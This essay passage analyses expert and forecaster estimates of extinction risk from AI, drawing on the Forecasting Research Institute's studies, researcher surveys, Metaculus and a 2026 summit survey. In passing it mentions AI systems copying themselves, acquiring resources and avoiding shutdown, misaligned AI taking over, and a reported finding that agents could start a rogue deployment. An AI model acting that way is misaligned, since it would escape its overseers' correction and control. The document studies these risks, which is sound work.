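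Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. But the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. These forecasters were predicting over a much shorter period than the tournament's participants, so their success doesn't make forecasts for 2100 much more credible.

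### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

After the tournament, critics suggested that the groups had disagreed because they hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

In the tournament, the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The two groups debated for eight weeks, online and in video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

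The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A worldwide dictatorship wouldn't qualify unless it had one of those effects, so the definition is much closer to extinction than Ord's.

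| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
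| AI causes at least one of a wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Two months of argument barely changed anyone's mind. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

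Sceptics thought a disaster that killed 60% of people was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. The concerned group gave the two much closer probabilities. The sceptics therefore seem to have put far more weight on the difficulty of killing the last survivors. But even the groups' estimates for the 60% disaster differed by a factor of 32, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would cause a huge disaster before 2100.

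The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years, when the question also covered more outcomes: extinction that AI caused intentionally, by accident or through misuse, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The longer period and the wider set of outcomes probably both contributed to the agreement. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The sceptics had also guessed that AI wouldn't displace humans until 2450, which gave them a reason to assign even less of that probability to this century.

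The 30% is not evidence for the technology route, even though both risks build up slowly. Its misuse component may belong to that route, but it also includes misaligned AI, which doesn't. An AI that took over gradually and wiped people out in 2600 would belong on the separate line for gradual loss of control. The 30% also includes some outcomes in which people live miserably rather than die.

### What the sceptics were sceptical about

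Asked for their best arguments, the sceptics mostly argued against an AI that turns on people. They said that AI might not want to harm anyone, that developers would probably work out how to control it, that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone would be difficult, and that 2100 was too soon. One wrote that AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives. Apart from the difficulty of killing everyone, these arguments have little bearing on a chemist who uses an obedient AI to help build a mirror bacterium. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore better evidence of doubt about AI takeover than of doubt about dangerous inventions.

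The study also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's forecasts the most. Sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power in harmful ways. The concerned group's tended to be about progress on alignment. Sceptics may have expected either people or an AI to use the lethal technologies, since a new weapon would make it easier for either to kill everyone.

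The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people within each group disagreed about which dangers from AI were most likely, and it leaves identifying their different "stories" to future research. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a single cause to all 11 sceptics.

One crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would have alarmed both groups. Karger says that sceptics gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Because they thought it so unlikely, a negative result would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

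METR concluded in 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. This falls short of the crux, because such agents might be easy to shut down, but it is closer than people who gave the crux a 1% chance probably expected. A sceptic who stands by the 2023 reasoning should probably have raised their estimate of extinction risk since then, though not necessarily as high as 1%.

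Even the best cruxes would resolve little of the disagreement. For a typical pair of participants, one from each group, learning the answer to the METR question would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues think part of the remaining disagreement comes from more general differences in outlook. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

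A reader of the institute's summary suggested that sceptics have an easier task, because they can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone predicting it has to explain how it would happen. Another reader agreed, but replied that if people with a good forecasting record aren't persuaded by a long argument, that is a strong sign it is too weak. Both points have some force, and they also apply to the technology route, since no invention has yet come close to killing everyone.

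### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than tournaments, but require much less thought from each person. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on a campaign website, cites a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading AI conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers in a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the corresponding figure for 2023 as 38%, assuming that someone develops AI able to outperform humans at every task.

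The 38% is the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10%, not their estimate of the risk, and most researchers could still have put the risk near zero. The phrase "extremely bad" also lets respondents decide which outcomes besides extinction to count, so a researcher worried only about permanent dictatorship could reasonably have answered 10%. These surveys show that serious worry about AI is common among researchers, but they don't tell us the probability of extinction by either route.

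Forecasts on the website Metaculus use a more precise definition. lbiii (2024) asks whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and the site's users give this a 2% chance, which is between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. Users also give a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. This forecast does separate out one cause, but the other 73% isn't an estimate for the technology route, because it could include an ordinary war or a natural pandemic. It also covers catastrophes that most people would survive.

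Another Metaculus forecast gives a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million. Rodriguez was more optimistic, and thought extinction fairly unlikely even with 800,000 survivors. This may be partly because she mostly considered what survivors would do after the original disaster was over, when in fact whatever had killed 95% of people might still be killing the survivors.

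### Who answers, and what the answers leave out

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, and it combined extinction with outcomes that everybody might survive. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

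Another respondent gave the clearest statement in these surveys of something like the technology route. They thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about and expected it mostly from "effects downstream of technological advancement". Their example was a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. If that war used weapons that already exist, it would count towards the technology route only if faster research had caused the collapse. We also can't tell how common this view is from one comment among 59 responses.

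The respondents' spending priorities don't settle the question either. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. Someone who considers misaligned AI the greater danger could still answer this way if they thought enough people were already working on it. Similarly, the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to allocate an extra $10,000.

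The people at the summit had chosen to work on existential risk, so a high median is unsurprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a population of 1,000 put the risk at 25% and the other 900 put it at 0.1%. If the worried people are 20 times as likely to join the field, they will make up 69% of it. A survey of the field would then give a median of 25%, although the median for the whole population is 0.1%. A commenter on the summit survey also objected that the organisers had invited people partly from one circle of opinion and given them essays from that circle to read.

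Selection can lower estimates too. Superforecasters earned the title on questions about the next year or two, where predicting that little will change is often the best strategy. Nobody has tested whether this habit works for unprecedented events decades away. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI researchers least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety are also the least worried. They might worry more if they learned more, or they might have avoided the subject because they found it unconvincing. The 2023 collaboration is modest evidence against the first explanation, because its sceptics read the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their views.

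The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how divided experts are. Averaging them to get about 10% wouldn't help, because the result would depend on the institute's decision to recruit 11 people from each side.

Comparing answers from the same people removes some of these problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biology and nuclear war. A generally gloomy forecaster would therefore give higher estimates for both routes, and the ratio between them might change much less than the total. To measure that ratio, a survey would have to ask each person for two probabilities of extinction by the same date, one for extinction caused by AI systems that had escaped control after rapid self-improvement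 and one for extinction caused by people using technologies that AI had brought forward.
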